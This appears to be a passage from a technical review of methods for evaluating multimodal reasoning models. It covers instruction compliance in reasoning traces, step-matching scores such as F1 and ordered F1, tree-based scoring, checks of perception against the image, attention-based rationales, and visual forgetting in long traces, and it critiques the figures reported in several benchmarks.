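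These results are all text-only, and there is much less evidence for multimodal models. Yeo and Kim turned reasoning on and off in four multimodal models. Reasoning generally helped the GPT-5.4 models and often hurt the Claude models, particularly when the user contradicted the system message. However, their score for this comparison combines accuracy with compliance, so either could have changed. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes additional training that improved both instruction following and mathematical reasoning in a multimodal model. Neither result shows what happens to compliance when a developer trains a multimodal model to reason. Finding out would require testing the same model before and after that training and scoring compliance and accuracy separately.

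### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Compliance tests normally score the reply and ignore the reasoning trace. But an evaluator may want the trace to follow instructions too. For example, a trace would be easier to grade if its steps were numbered and each cited part of the image.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open, text-only models on 300 problems, each with an instruction about the reasoning trace, such as to reason in French, avoid commas or use only capital letters. On average, the models followed these instructions 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the reply. None of the models produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. The 15.6% includes some compliance by chance, because some instructions set a word limit, and Kwon and colleagues chose each limit so that about a fifth of the model's ordinary traces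 would meet it anyway.

A simpler test had similar results. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) instructed models to begin their traces with the sentence "I am a large language model." Only two models did so on more than half of the 198 science questions, and both only slightly exceeded half. Some others put the sentence at the start of the reply instead, which suggests they registered the instruction but applied it in the wrong place. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models also keep thinking when told not to.

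Training can help, but Kwon and colleagues raised one model's compliance in the reasoning trace only from 11% to 27%. An evaluator who needs numbered steps may therefore have to ask for them in the reply instead.

### When a good response breaks an instruction

Full compliance can make a response worse. Suppose a doctor uploads an X-ray of a healthy wrist and writes, "Describe the fracture in one sentence and give its location." A model that invents a fracture near the thumb meets both constraints and scores 100%. A model that replies, "I see no fracture in this X-ray," meets only the length limit and scores 50%, although its reply is far more helpful.

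*Judge Before Answer* (2025) reports that current models often accept false premises in questions about images and give confident but unreliable answers. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) describes a related error, in which a model follows a written description that the image contradicts. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) includes requests that a model cannot fully comply with because their conditions cannot all be true at once.

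Instructions from different people can also conflict. In Yeo and Kim's tests, Qwen3-VL-32B followed the system message 60.9% of the time when the user's request was compatible with it, but only 8.4% when the user told the model to ignore it. A test that checked only the user's instructions could count many of those failures as successes. Evaluators therefore need to decide whose instructions take priority before scoring.

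When an instruction contains a false premise, an evaluator can remove the constraints that depend on it, keep the others, and record separately whether the response corrects the mistake. The honest reply about the wrist would then meet its one remaining constraint and get credit for the correction. The evaluator has to identify false premises in advance, because otherwise a model could avoid any difficult instruction by claiming that its premise is false.

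## How are reasoning steps compared with a reference solution?

Evaluators who want to score a reasoning trace often prepare reference steps, a list of the steps that a good solution should contain. They split the model's trace into steps, match these to the reference steps and count the matches. The counts give two scores:

Precision = model steps that match / all model steps

Recall = reference steps that match / all reference steps

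Low precision means that the model wrote steps that the reference lacks. Low recall means that reference steps are missing from the trace. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When precision and recall differ widely, F1 is close to the lower of the two. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by writing only a single safe step or by listing everything that might be relevant.

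### Matching with a grader

*LlamaV-o1* (Thawakar, Dissanayake et al., 2025) introduced an early multimodal benchmark of this kind, with 4,173 manually checked steps for just over 1,000 questions. A month later, in February 2025, *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,130 questions, 837 of which require reasoning. Those 837 questions have 3,865 key steps in total, some of which are conclusions and others observations about the image. GPT-4o drafted solutions from the correct answers, and human annotators used the drafts to write the key steps. If a problem had more than one solution, the annotators had to write out each one.

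GPT-4o also grades the traces. For recall, it checks whether the trace contains each key step from the annotated solution that the trace matches best. For precision, it splits the trace into steps and judges each inference and image description, leaving out background such as formulas. A step counts as correct if it appears in the reference or if GPT-4o judges it logically correct or true to the image, so a sound step missing from the reference doesn't lower precision.

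One problem asks for the area of a hexagon made up of two squares and two triangles. The reference solution has six key steps and gives an area of 688. The model found the side and area of the smaller square, but got the area of the triangles wrong and answered 216. Its recall was 2/6 and its precision 2/5, which gives an F1 of 0.36.

Kimi k1.5 had the highest overall F1, 64.2%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o, but this difference means little because Kimi answered only 150 of the questions. Two models that write long traces, QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B, had higher accuracy than GPT-4o on reasoning questions (by 0.4 and 1.2 points) but lower recall (by 0.7 and 2.0 points). Jiang and colleagues conclude that long traces sometimes leave out steps even when they reach a correct answer, but gaps this small are weak evidence for that.

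Jiang and colleagues treat F1 as a measure of quality and add separate measures of robustness and efficiency. For robustness, they ask each question twice, once with a prompt to reason step by step and once with a prompt to answer directly:

Stability = step-by-step accuracy − direct accuracy, on perception questions

Efficacy = step-by-step accuracy − direct accuracy, on reasoning questions

GPT-4o's efficacy was 5.1 points, so writing out its reasoning helped. InternVL2.5-8B's stability was −6.8 points, so it did better on simple visual questions without a reasoning trace. Because both measures compare final answers, they show whether writing a trace helps the model, not whether the trace is good. They also fail for models such as QVQ-72B, which wrote long explanations even when prompted not to.

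The first efficiency measure, the relevance rate, starts from the share r of steps that work towards the answer. Jiang and colleagues then stretch it to make differences between models easier to see:

Relevance rate = (r − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8)

A model with 98% relevant steps scores 90%, but one with 90% relevant steps scores 50%. The second measure, reflection quality, is the share of a model's attempts to check its own work that either correct a mistake or confirm a conclusion in a new way. QVQ-72B scored 62% and Kimi k1.5 72%. Models that cannot reflect get 100% by default, so a perfect score may only mean that the model never checks its work.

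### Matching by similarity

*Beyond Final Answers* replaces the grader with a program that compares steps by meaning. Its benchmark, CRYSTAL, released in March 2026, has 6,372 questions from five older tests. Nearly half are competition mathematics, and the rest cover school science, everyday photographs, fine visual details and charts.

Models wrote most of the reference material. Four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-76B, Gemma3-27B and Llama-4-Maverick) each received the image, the question and the correct answer, and listed the steps leading to that answer. This usually produced 20 to 60 candidate steps per question. A program grouped candidates with similar meanings, kept one from each group and ordered them. A fifth model, Molmo-72B, then checked for contradictions, unexplained jumps, claims the image does not support and steps that do not lead to the answer. A trained annotator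 then checked for the same problems and could edit the list or send the question back to the start. Fewer than 5% of questions had to go through the process again. The finished references have 3 to 42 steps, with an average of 11.6.

To score a model, the program turns every step into an embedding and measures the similarity between each model step and each reference step. Two steps can match if their similarity is at least 0.35. The program pairs steps one to one, so a model step that covers two reference steps gets credit for only one. It then calculates precision, recall and F1 for each question and averages each over all questions.

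A second score takes account of order. The program finds the largest set of matched steps that appear in the same order in the trace as in the reference, and divides its size by the number of matched steps:

Ordered F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × share in order)

Suppose the reference for the library chart has six steps:

1. The chart shows loans for four months.
2. April has the tallest bar.
3. April's bar reaches 65.
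4. March has the shortest bar.
5. March's bar reaches 30.
6. 65 − 30 = 35.

A model writes four steps: "March is at 30. April is at 65. The bars have no printed numbers. 65 − 30 = 35." Its first, second and fourth steps match reference steps 5, 3 and 6, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 0.60. Only two of the three matched steps count as in order, because the model gives March before April and the reference gives April first. Ordered F1 is therefore 0.60 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3), or 0.54. The response gets this score even though every step is true, the answer is correct, and the order in which the bars are read doesn't matter.

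*Beyond Final Answers* tested 20 models, but newer models have since replaced all of them. The last column below shows the average number of steps a model wrote divided by 11.6, the average number of steps in a reference solution.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | Steps written | Steps ÷ 11.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.99% | 0.612 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 5.29 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.59% | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 7.57 | 0.65 |
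| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.95% | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 17.10 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.22% | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 10.56 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.35% | 0.564 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 4.64 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.66% | 0.512 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 3.94 | 0.34 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 20 models, and GPT-5-mini had the highest F1. The paper concludes that accuracy and reasoning quality diverge, and then uses a score like F1 as a training reward. It also notes that no OpenAI model helped write the references, so GPT-5-mini's top F1 suggests that the benchmark does not simply favour the models that did. But a model's F1 depends heavily on how many steps it wrote.

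### What low recall means

In 19 of the 20 models, precision was higher than recall. *Beyond Final Answers* calls this cherry-picking, meaning that the models state a few safe steps and omit the rest of their reasoning.

One-to-one matching produces the same pattern whenever a trace is shorter than its reference. Each match counts once towards precision and once towards recall, so for any question:

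precision × steps written = recall × reference steps

If at least one step matches, precision is higher than recall exactly when the model writes fewer steps than the reference. The 19 models all averaged fewer than 11.6 steps, while the exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 17.1. The finding therefore shows that most models wrote fewer steps than the reference, but not that they left out anything a solution needs.

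The same rule limits recall. A model that writes five steps can match at most five of twelve reference steps. GPT-5 wrote 46% as many steps as the references contain, and its recall was 0.479, about as high as its step count allowed. Recall can slightly exceed the ratio of step counts because the paper averages recall question by question, while the ratio divides one average by another. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 Instant and LLaVA-v1.6-7B were also close to their limits.

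The paper gives two reasons to think the omissions are genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765, so a model can cover most of a reference. Models that write few steps can still have a precision above 0.96, so nearly all the steps they do write match the references. Both points are true, but neither shows that the missing steps were necessary. Gemini wrote three times as many steps as GPT-5 but answered fewer questions correctly.

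The instructions probably explain much of the difference in length. A prompt for the models that wrote the references described 15 to 20 items as typical. The prompt for the tested models asked for enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler", and it told them not to reveal their internal reasoning. The scored steps are therefore an explanation written on request, and their number is weak evidence of how much reasoning a model did.

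Some reference steps are also unnecessary. In a puzzle about a girl turning left and right through a maze of paths, one reference step states that the answer format is multiple choice. In a question about a bar chart, the last reference step is "Return the numeric value." Leaving out these steps lowers a model's recall, even though they contain no reasoning.

The effect can be severe, as the paper's own example of cherry-picking shows. The question asks how the shaded areas of three squares compare, and the reference has 31 steps. Qwen3-VL-32B calculated each area, found that all three were equal and chose the correct option. All six of its steps matched the reference, but its recall was 6/31, or 0.19, and its F1 was 0.32. The paper's criticism is that the model skipped the midpoints, diagonals and congruent triangles. However, no six-step solution could have scored higher, and calculating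 the areas is a valid way to compare them. To show that an omission matters, an evaluator would have to show that the answer does not follow without the missing step.

### Does a match mean that the step is true?

As with final answers, a program that measures text similarity can miss a decisive difference between two reasoning steps. For example, it may well match "April's bar reaches 70" with "April's bar reaches 65".

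In one example from *Beyond Final Answers*, MiniCPM-v2.6-8B wrote three steps for a geometry problem, starting with the false claim that a triangle with two equal sides is equilateral. All three steps matched the reference, so its precision was a perfect 1.0. Its F1 was low (0.21) only because the reference had 25 steps. Across the benchmark, LLaVA-v1.6-7B answered three-quarters of the questions wrongly but had higher precision than GPT-5.

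Precision can also fall for reasons unrelated to errors. Gemma3-12B wrote eight steps about a chart, two with wrong numbers, and its precision was 0.75. The reference had only six steps, so the highest possible precision for eight steps was 6/8, and correcting both numbers would not have raised it. The paper nevertheless treats the score as evidence of the two mistakes. The trace's F1 of 0.86 was also the highest possible for eight steps on this question, even though the trace led to the wrong answer.

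The researchers tested the matching against human judgement on 100 pairs of steps. One annotator, who could not see the similarity scores, decided whether the two steps in each pair meant the same thing.

| Similarity | Pairs | Program and annotator agree |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 (no match) | 47 | 47 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.70 and above | 9 | 8 |

Overall agreement was 84%. The paper reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.534, but the counts in the table imply about 0.68.

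The annotator disagreed with the program only about pairs it had accepted, rejecting 16 of those 53 pairs (30%). *Beyond Final Answers* emphasises that the program made no mistakes below the threshold, but precision and recall depend on the pairs it accepts. If it wrongly accepted 30% of GPT-5's matches, for example, GPT-5's true precision would be about 0.65 instead of 0.925. The actual error rate is unknown because the researchers deliberately chose many borderline pairs. Raising the threshold might not help much, since the annotator rejected 10 of the 34 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.50.

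The researchers also tried four embedding programs at five thresholds and found that the ranking of five models stayed the same. They take this as indirect evidence that the matching agrees with human judgement. However, all four programs measure similarity of meaning, so they may all match steps whose numbers are wrong. Changing the program also doesn't change how many steps each model wrote. The researchers chose the program that gave the highest average F1, but a higher F1 doesn't mean that its matches are more accurate.

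In *MM-THEBench*, Huang and colleagues instruct the grader to accept a full match only if the model's step is also factually correct or logically consistent. This stricter rule would exclude the false claim about the triangle if the grader notices the mistake.

### What the order score measures

*Beyond Final Answers* also concludes that no model keeps its reasoning in a coherent order. None of the models with the highest F1 had more than 60% of its matched steps in the reference order, and GPT-5-mini had 56%.

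These figures are surprisingly close to chance. Shuffling seven steps at random would still leave an average of about 49% counted as in order. GPT-5-mini matched about seven steps per question, so by this measure its explanations were only slightly better organised than a shuffled list. That is hard to believe of a model that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

A likelier explanation is that many steps have no fixed order. One question asks which way a dog is walking, and its reference solution mentions the dog's head, its body, the motion blur and the leash before giving the direction. A model could make those four observations in any order. Wrong matches would also scramble the order, because they link a step to the wrong place in the reference. A better score would penalise a step only for coming before something it depends on. Ordered F1 does not model such dependencies,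 a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### Scoring a tree of steps

Wang and Zang's Reasoning Process Tree Score (RPTS), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does represent these dependencies. It arranges a trace as a tree. The leaves are clues from the image or text, and every other node is a conclusion drawn from the clues or conclusions below it. For the library chart, the model reads each bar from the image, then subtracts one reading from the other. The tree is the same whichever bar the model reads first.

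GPT-4 first rewrites the trace as a series of premises and conclusions. Each step i then gets a score sᵢ from 0 to 1. If a conclusion comes straight from the image, its score is its similarity to the correct observation. For any other step, GPT-4 judges whether the premises support the conclusion, without seeing the rest of the trace. If a step scores below 0.5, GPT-4 scores it again, with all the text clues and earlier conclusions as possible premises. The new score is multiplied by 0.8 as a penalty for citing the wrong premises, and the higher of the two scores is kept.

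The overall score is a weighted average:

wᵢ = λ^|h_f − hᵢ|

RPTS = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here hᵢ is the step's height, the number of links on the longest path down to a clue. The evaluator chooses h_f, the height to emphasise, and λ, which controls how quickly the weights shrink with distance from h_f. Wang and Zang set h_f to 1 and λ to 0.9, which gives slightly more weight to the first conclusions drawn from the clues.

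In response B to the library chart, the model misread both bars, subtracted correctly and got the right answer. The two readings are at height 1 and have a weight of 1 each, and the subtraction is at height 2 and has a weight of 0.9. If the wrong readings score 0 and the subtraction scores 1, RPTS is 0.9/2.9, or 0.31. In response C, the model read both bars correctly but subtracted incorrectly, so RPTS is 2/2.9, or 0.69. RPTS therefore ranks C above B, the reverse of their ranking by answer accuracy.

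Wang and Zang tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 390 short reasoning problems. In each one, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement, so guessing would be right half the time. They then recalculated accuracy, counting correct answers only if their RPTS was at least 0.5.

| Model (English questions) | Accuracy | RPTS | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
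| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| InternVL2-76B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llava-Next-7B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Llava-Next-7B lost nearly half of its correct answers in the removal, while GPT-4o lost hardly any. InternVL2-76B was less accurate than Llama-3.2-90B but did better after the removal, so the ranking depends on the measure.

The size of these losses depends on the settings. For InternVL2-26B, 10.3% of all answers were correct but had a low RPTS when every step had equal weight. This rose to 18.2% with λ at 0.2, which made the first conclusions count for most of the score. Grading errors can also move a trace with a score near 0.5 across the cut-off, since GPT-4's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on 200 examples.

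When λ is 0, only one height counts, which helps to locate mistakes. The open models generally did poorly at height 1, where they draw their first conclusions from the clues. Wang and Zang then scored conclusions from text and images separately. Llama-3.2-90B scored 0.79 on text and 0.58 on images, and GPT-4o scored 0.88 and 0.72. Much of the bad reasoning therefore started with misreading the picture.

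RPTS has no equivalent of recall. Some models repeated the same logically sound sentence without reaching the conclusion and still scored fairly high. Evaluators who use a tree score need a separate check that the trace reaches the answer.

### Valid solutions that no reference contains

Many problems have more than one good solution. To find the gap between the busiest and quietest months on a bar chart, a model could count the gridlines between the tops of the two bars without reading either value. It would get the correct answer, but most of its steps would be missing from a reference solution that subtracts 30 from 65.

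One remedy is to write several references and use the best match, as Jiang and colleagues do. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* does the same for its 283 graduate-level problems. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. A model can calculate each mass's contribution directly or use the inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4, working with an image generator, used the first method and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second. Both got the right answer, and they scored 0.65 and 0.70 against the solutions they resembled most. Across the benchmark, the same trace could get very different scores depending on which valid reference it was compared with.

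However, experts wrote a second reference solution for only 72 of the 283 problems, and a third for only 14. On the 211 problems with a single reference, a model that uses an unusual but correct method can still get a low score. Even with a suitable reference, the two correct solutions above scored well below 1, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 30% of the reasoning is wrong.

References can also favor solutions that take a particular form. Those in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* contain an average of 3.3 images, and models that write only text get no credit for these steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38.3% of the problems with text answers correctly but had an overall reasoning score of 38.1, while GPT-5.4 with its image generator answered 33.2% correctly and scored 71.5. On how well their written steps covered the reference, a grader gave Gemini 71.5 and GPT-5.4 74.5, so most of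 the difference in their overall scores comes from the missing images.

Another remedy is to add a third score for steps the grader cannot judge. *MMReason* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives each step 1 if it is correct, 0 if it is incorrect and 0.5 if the grader cannot tell even with the reference, then averages these scores over the trace. In one example, a model had to work out the opening balance of a loan. Three of its five steps were correct, one was unverifiable and one was wrong, so the trace scored 3.5/5, or 0.7, even though the final answer was wrong.

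This penalizes an unfamiliar method less than counting it as a failure to match would. But a correct solution that the grader cannot follow would get only 0.5, the same as a trace too vague for anyone to verify. Step scoring does pick up differences that accuracy misses. In June 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered about 25% of the questions correctly, but their step scores were 42.1%, 36.1% and 33.3%.

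Evaluators could also ask a grader whether each step is sound without giving it a reference. Jiang and colleagues warn against this for hard visual problems, because the grader may be unable to solve them. A reference is more useful as evidence for the grader than as a list of steps that every solution has to reproduce.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, use a reference in this more flexible way to train a model. Their grader counts the reference steps whose main conclusion appears in the trace, and notes any that the model reached through invented values or unsupported assumptions. It also counts steps that help to solve the problem even if the reference divides the work differently, and valid extra steps such as checking a result or ruling out an alternative. An evaluator who reported these counts separately could tell a short solution from an incomplete one, and an unusual method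 from a wrong one. In the example of the three squares, Qwen3-VL-32B would have a low count of reference steps, but its calculations could still get credit as useful steps.

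## Does the reasoning describe the image correctly?

In a text-only problem, anyone with the prompt can check whether a reasoning trace states the facts correctly. In a multimodal problem, some of the facts are in the image, and the model has to extract them before it can reason about them. A trace can therefore be well written and logical but rely on something that isn't in the image.

In response B to the library chart, the model misread two bars. These are perception errors, because they misdescribe the image. Response C contains an inference error, because the model read both bars correctly and then subtracted wrongly. A grader can find the mistake in C by checking the arithmetic alone, but needs the chart to find the mistakes in B.

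Perception errors, such as misreading a chart, are common. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the wrong responses that Vision-R1, an open reasoning model, gave on four tests. Perception errors accounted for 55% of these responses, logical errors for 33%, and knowledge errors, such as wrong facts about the world, for the rest. A grader that checked only the logic would have missed the main fault in more than half of them.

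### Checking each sentence against the image

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, score perception separately from inference. Their grader, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the image, the question and the trace, and starts by describing the image in its own words. It then labels each sentence of the trace as perception, if it describes the image, or as reasoning, if it draws a conclusion that goes beyond description. Last, it marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image. "Faithful" here means visually grounded. The result is the unfaithful perception rate (UPR):

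UPR = perception sentences that misdescribe the image / all perception sentences

Response B has two perception sentences, both wrong, so its UPR is 100%. Response C has a UPR of 0%, although its answer is wrong.

The rate weights every perception sentence equally, so a mistake about the background counts as much as one that decides the answer. A model could also lower its UPR by adding easy, true descriptions. And if the grader labels "Since April reached 70, the gap must be 35" as reasoning, the rate doesn't count the false reading in it.

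Uppaal and colleagues tested four open models from 2025, all with 7 billion parameters. The table gives percentages before and after they applied a correction method.

| Model and test | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
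| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

Uppaal and colleagues describe the link between answer accuracy and UPR as weak. In the original MMVP scores, higher accuracy even seemed to go with more perception errors. OpenVLThinker had the highest accuracy and the highest rate of perception errors, and MM-Eureka had the lowest of both. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but accuracy was not a reliable guide to how correctly these four described images.

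The correction method uses a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find the first sentence that misdescribes the image. The original model has up to three attempts to rewrite that sentence, then continues its reasoning from there. The method fixed 3,315 of 5,532 flagged sentences, or 60%.

UPR fell sharply in every test, but part of that fall was almost guaranteed. The model that flags sentences and the model that grades them agree nearly perfectly about which ones are wrong (an F1 of 0.98), so a sentence rewritten to satisfy the first will usually satisfy the second. Accuracy also rose in five of the six rows, which is more independent evidence. But the second model sees the image and is much stronger than the first, so its objections can reveal the answer. For example, if the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat, rejecting the sentence "She has no hat" reveals that she is.

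Other checkers worked less well on MMVP. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences, its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, UPR fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%, so fewer recorded perception errors do not reliably lead to better answers.

### Where the model attends

A model may describe an image correctly by guessing, so *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) estimates which part of the image the model uses when it produces an output. It calls this part the visual rationale, which is different from a written reasoning trace. The estimate is based on attention, the weights that control how much information the model takes from each earlier token, including the visual tokens, as it processes a word.

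Their benchmark, from November 2026, has 1,000 images and 3,011 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects, actions and spatial relations. For each concept in an image, a mask marks the pixels that support it. To find a model's rationale for "traffic light", the researchers take the attention from those words to each part of the image and average it over all the model's layers. They stretch the result to the size of the image and compare it with the mask in two ways.

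Pointing accuracy is the share of concepts for which the pixel with the most attention lies inside the mask. Average precision (AP) takes account of the whole image. It ranks all the pixels by attention and calculates, for the top k pixels:

P(k) = mask pixels in the top k / k

R(k) = mask pixels in the top k / all mask pixels

AP = Σ (R(k) − R(k − 1)) × P(k)

Suppose April's bar covers two squares in a picture. If those squares rank first and fourth in attention, the model passes the pointing test, and its AP is ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 2/4, or 0.75. If they rank second and third, it fails the pointing test, but its AP is still ½ × 1/2 + ½ × 2/3, or 0.58.

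All the models process the same caption for each image, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the list of annotated concepts. If each model wrote its own, a model that mentioned only a large dog in the foreground could score higher than one that also tried to describe the dog's collar. When eight models wrote their own captions, their average AP rose from 27.9% to 38.8%. The drawback of a fixed caption is that the main scores measure where a model attends while it processes a description it didn't write.

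On the fixed captions, InternVL3.5-14B had the highest AP, 31.2%, and InternVL3.5-38B had the highest pointing accuracy, 38.7%. Random maps scored about 6% on both. Even the best model's attention therefore peaked outside the correct region for about three in five concepts.

The comparison of output with rationale uses captions that the eight models generated. CIDEr, one of two measures of output, scores a caption by its similarity to reference captions.

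| Model | Caption score (CIDEr) | AP | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.613 | 40.6% | 50.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.551 | 41.8% | 52.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.542 | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.494 | 34.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.468 | 34.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.466 | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.369 | 40.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.341 | 39.7% | 50.7% |

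The Gemma models wrote the lowest-scoring captions but better rationales than all the Qwen models. Among the InternVL models, the ranking by caption score is the exact reverse of the ranking by rationale score. Chen, Li and Peng report a correlation of only 0.176 between output and rationale scores, and conclude that rationales should be scored separately. With eight models, though, the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a strong positive one.

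The rationale scores also depend on how the researchers extract the rationales. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an AP of 28.4% with attention, close to the best models. With GradCAM, a gradient-based method, it scores 11.8%, among the worst. With LogitLens, which reads the model's internal representations, it ties for first at 17.0%. The researchers chose attention as their main method because it matched the masks best. But if a model relies on the wrong part of the image, the most accurate method would show a poor match.

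Some evidence suggests that the attention scores are meaningful. Across 16 models, AP had a correlation of 0.70 with the average score on three tests of hallucination, the tendency to describe things that are not there. This compares models, so it doesn't show that a particular word with a poor attention map is likely to be wrong.

### Choosing a chain instead of writing one

*MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests visual grounding with multiple-choice questions, which avoids both graders and attention maps. The model receives an image or video and several chains of three events, in which the first leads to the second and the second to the third. Only one chain is both supported by the image or video and logically coherent. Each of the others is meant to fail exactly one of these two conditions.

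Suppose a photograph shows a woman under an umbrella in the rain. The options might include:

- It starts to rain, she opens her umbrella, and her hair stays dry.
- It starts to snow, she pulls up her hood, and her hair stays dry.
- She opens her umbrella, this makes it rain, and the pavement gets wet.

The second chain makes sense but describes a different picture. The third mentions only things in the photograph but reverses cause and effect.

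A model that writes its own reasoning can describe only what is obvious and leave out whatever it is unsure about. Choosing between given chains forces it to reject specific false claims that sound plausible. Every model also faces the same claims, and a program can mark the answers against a key. However, a model that can recognise a false chain may still write one. The score is also a form of answer accuracy, so a model can pick the correct chain for a bad reason.

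The benchmark has 5,615 image questions with four options each, and 2,100 video questions. On image questions that require a single step of inference, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.1%, GPT-5 scored 63.6% and people scored 87.6%. On image questions that require several steps, their scores were 47.8%, 44.6% and 79.8%. The gap between models and people was much wider on videos, where the best of the 12 models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 32.0% and people scored 82.6%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

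Some of the scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing would get 25% of the image questions right, but LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 6.3% on the single-step ones. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, scored zero on the hardest videos. The program may have failed to extract some answers, or something about the false chains may have led the models to choose them over the true one. The paper does not explain these scores, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

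The same problem affects the test without images. GPT-5's single-step score fell from 63.6% to 14.6% when the researchers removed the image, which they present as evidence that the questions require vision. People without the image scored 24.7%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5 scored well below that, so it may have declined to answer. If so, the test doesn't show whether it could have found the correct chain from the text.

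Each false chain is labeled as contradicting the image or making no sense, but the published scores combine the two kinds, so they do not show which kind GPT-5 accepted more often.

### Do long traces lose touch with the image?

Reasoning step by step raised GPT-5's score on MM-CoT's single-step image questions from 63.6% to 71.6%. GPT-5 scored 69.1% when it instead answered and then reviewed its own reasoning, so more reasoning does not always improve accuracy.

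In September 2025, Tian and colleagues interrupted three open reasoning models at various points in their traces and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on vision, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

Most of Vision-R1's perception errors were "recoverable", meaning the model gave the correct answer when interrupted at some earlier point. The paper acknowledges that this measure is generous, because one correct answer at any point is enough. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

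The paper's explanation is "visual forgetting". In an example from a geometry test, the share of Vision-R1's attention on the image fell almost to nothing as the trace grew. To test whether this mattered, the researchers showed the models the image again at four places in the trace. Average accuracy rose by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" also helped, but less. These experiments are better evidence than the attention figures because they change what the model receives and measure the effect.

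They also trained a model to keep using the image. During training, they interrupted its traces at 20 random points and asked whether a statement about the image was true. The model's reward for correct judgements was:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(1.5 × position of k in the trace)

Here sₖ is 1 if the model judges statement k correctly and 0 if not, and the position runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A judgement at the end therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The model received this reward only when its final answer was also correct, so that it could not increase its reward by writing very short traces. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1% on four general tests, compared with 59.9% for the best earlier model of its size. The reward measures whether the model can still read the image late in a trace, not whether the sentences in the trace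 are true.

A November 2026 study by Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, complicates the explanation. It examined reasoning traces from four newer open models, including Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. These models often return to the image while reasoning and describe what it shows. In 42% of the traces, two of these descriptions contradicted each other and the model did not mark either as a mistake.

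Ma and colleagues compared traces with the same number of looks and found that the accuracy of the models' statements stayed within one point from the first look to the last, which suggests that the models were not gradually losing information about the image. Between one look and the next, 4.2% of statements changed from correct to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to correct.

This is evidence against a steady decline in the accuracy of what the models report, but it doesn't show that they continue to use the image, because a copied statement is as accurate as the original whether or not the model looks again. In 91% of the traces, at least one later look repeated an earlier statement, and only 20% contained a look that added information.

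The order of the statements had a much larger effect. The researchers took a correct and a wrong statement from the same trace, added both to its end and let the model answer. Accuracy was 82.8% when the correct statement came last and 20.9% when the wrong one did. When the researchers also told the model that its statements disagreed, without revealing which was right, accuracy rose to 66.6% with the wrong statement last and was almost unchanged, at 81.8%, with the correct one last.

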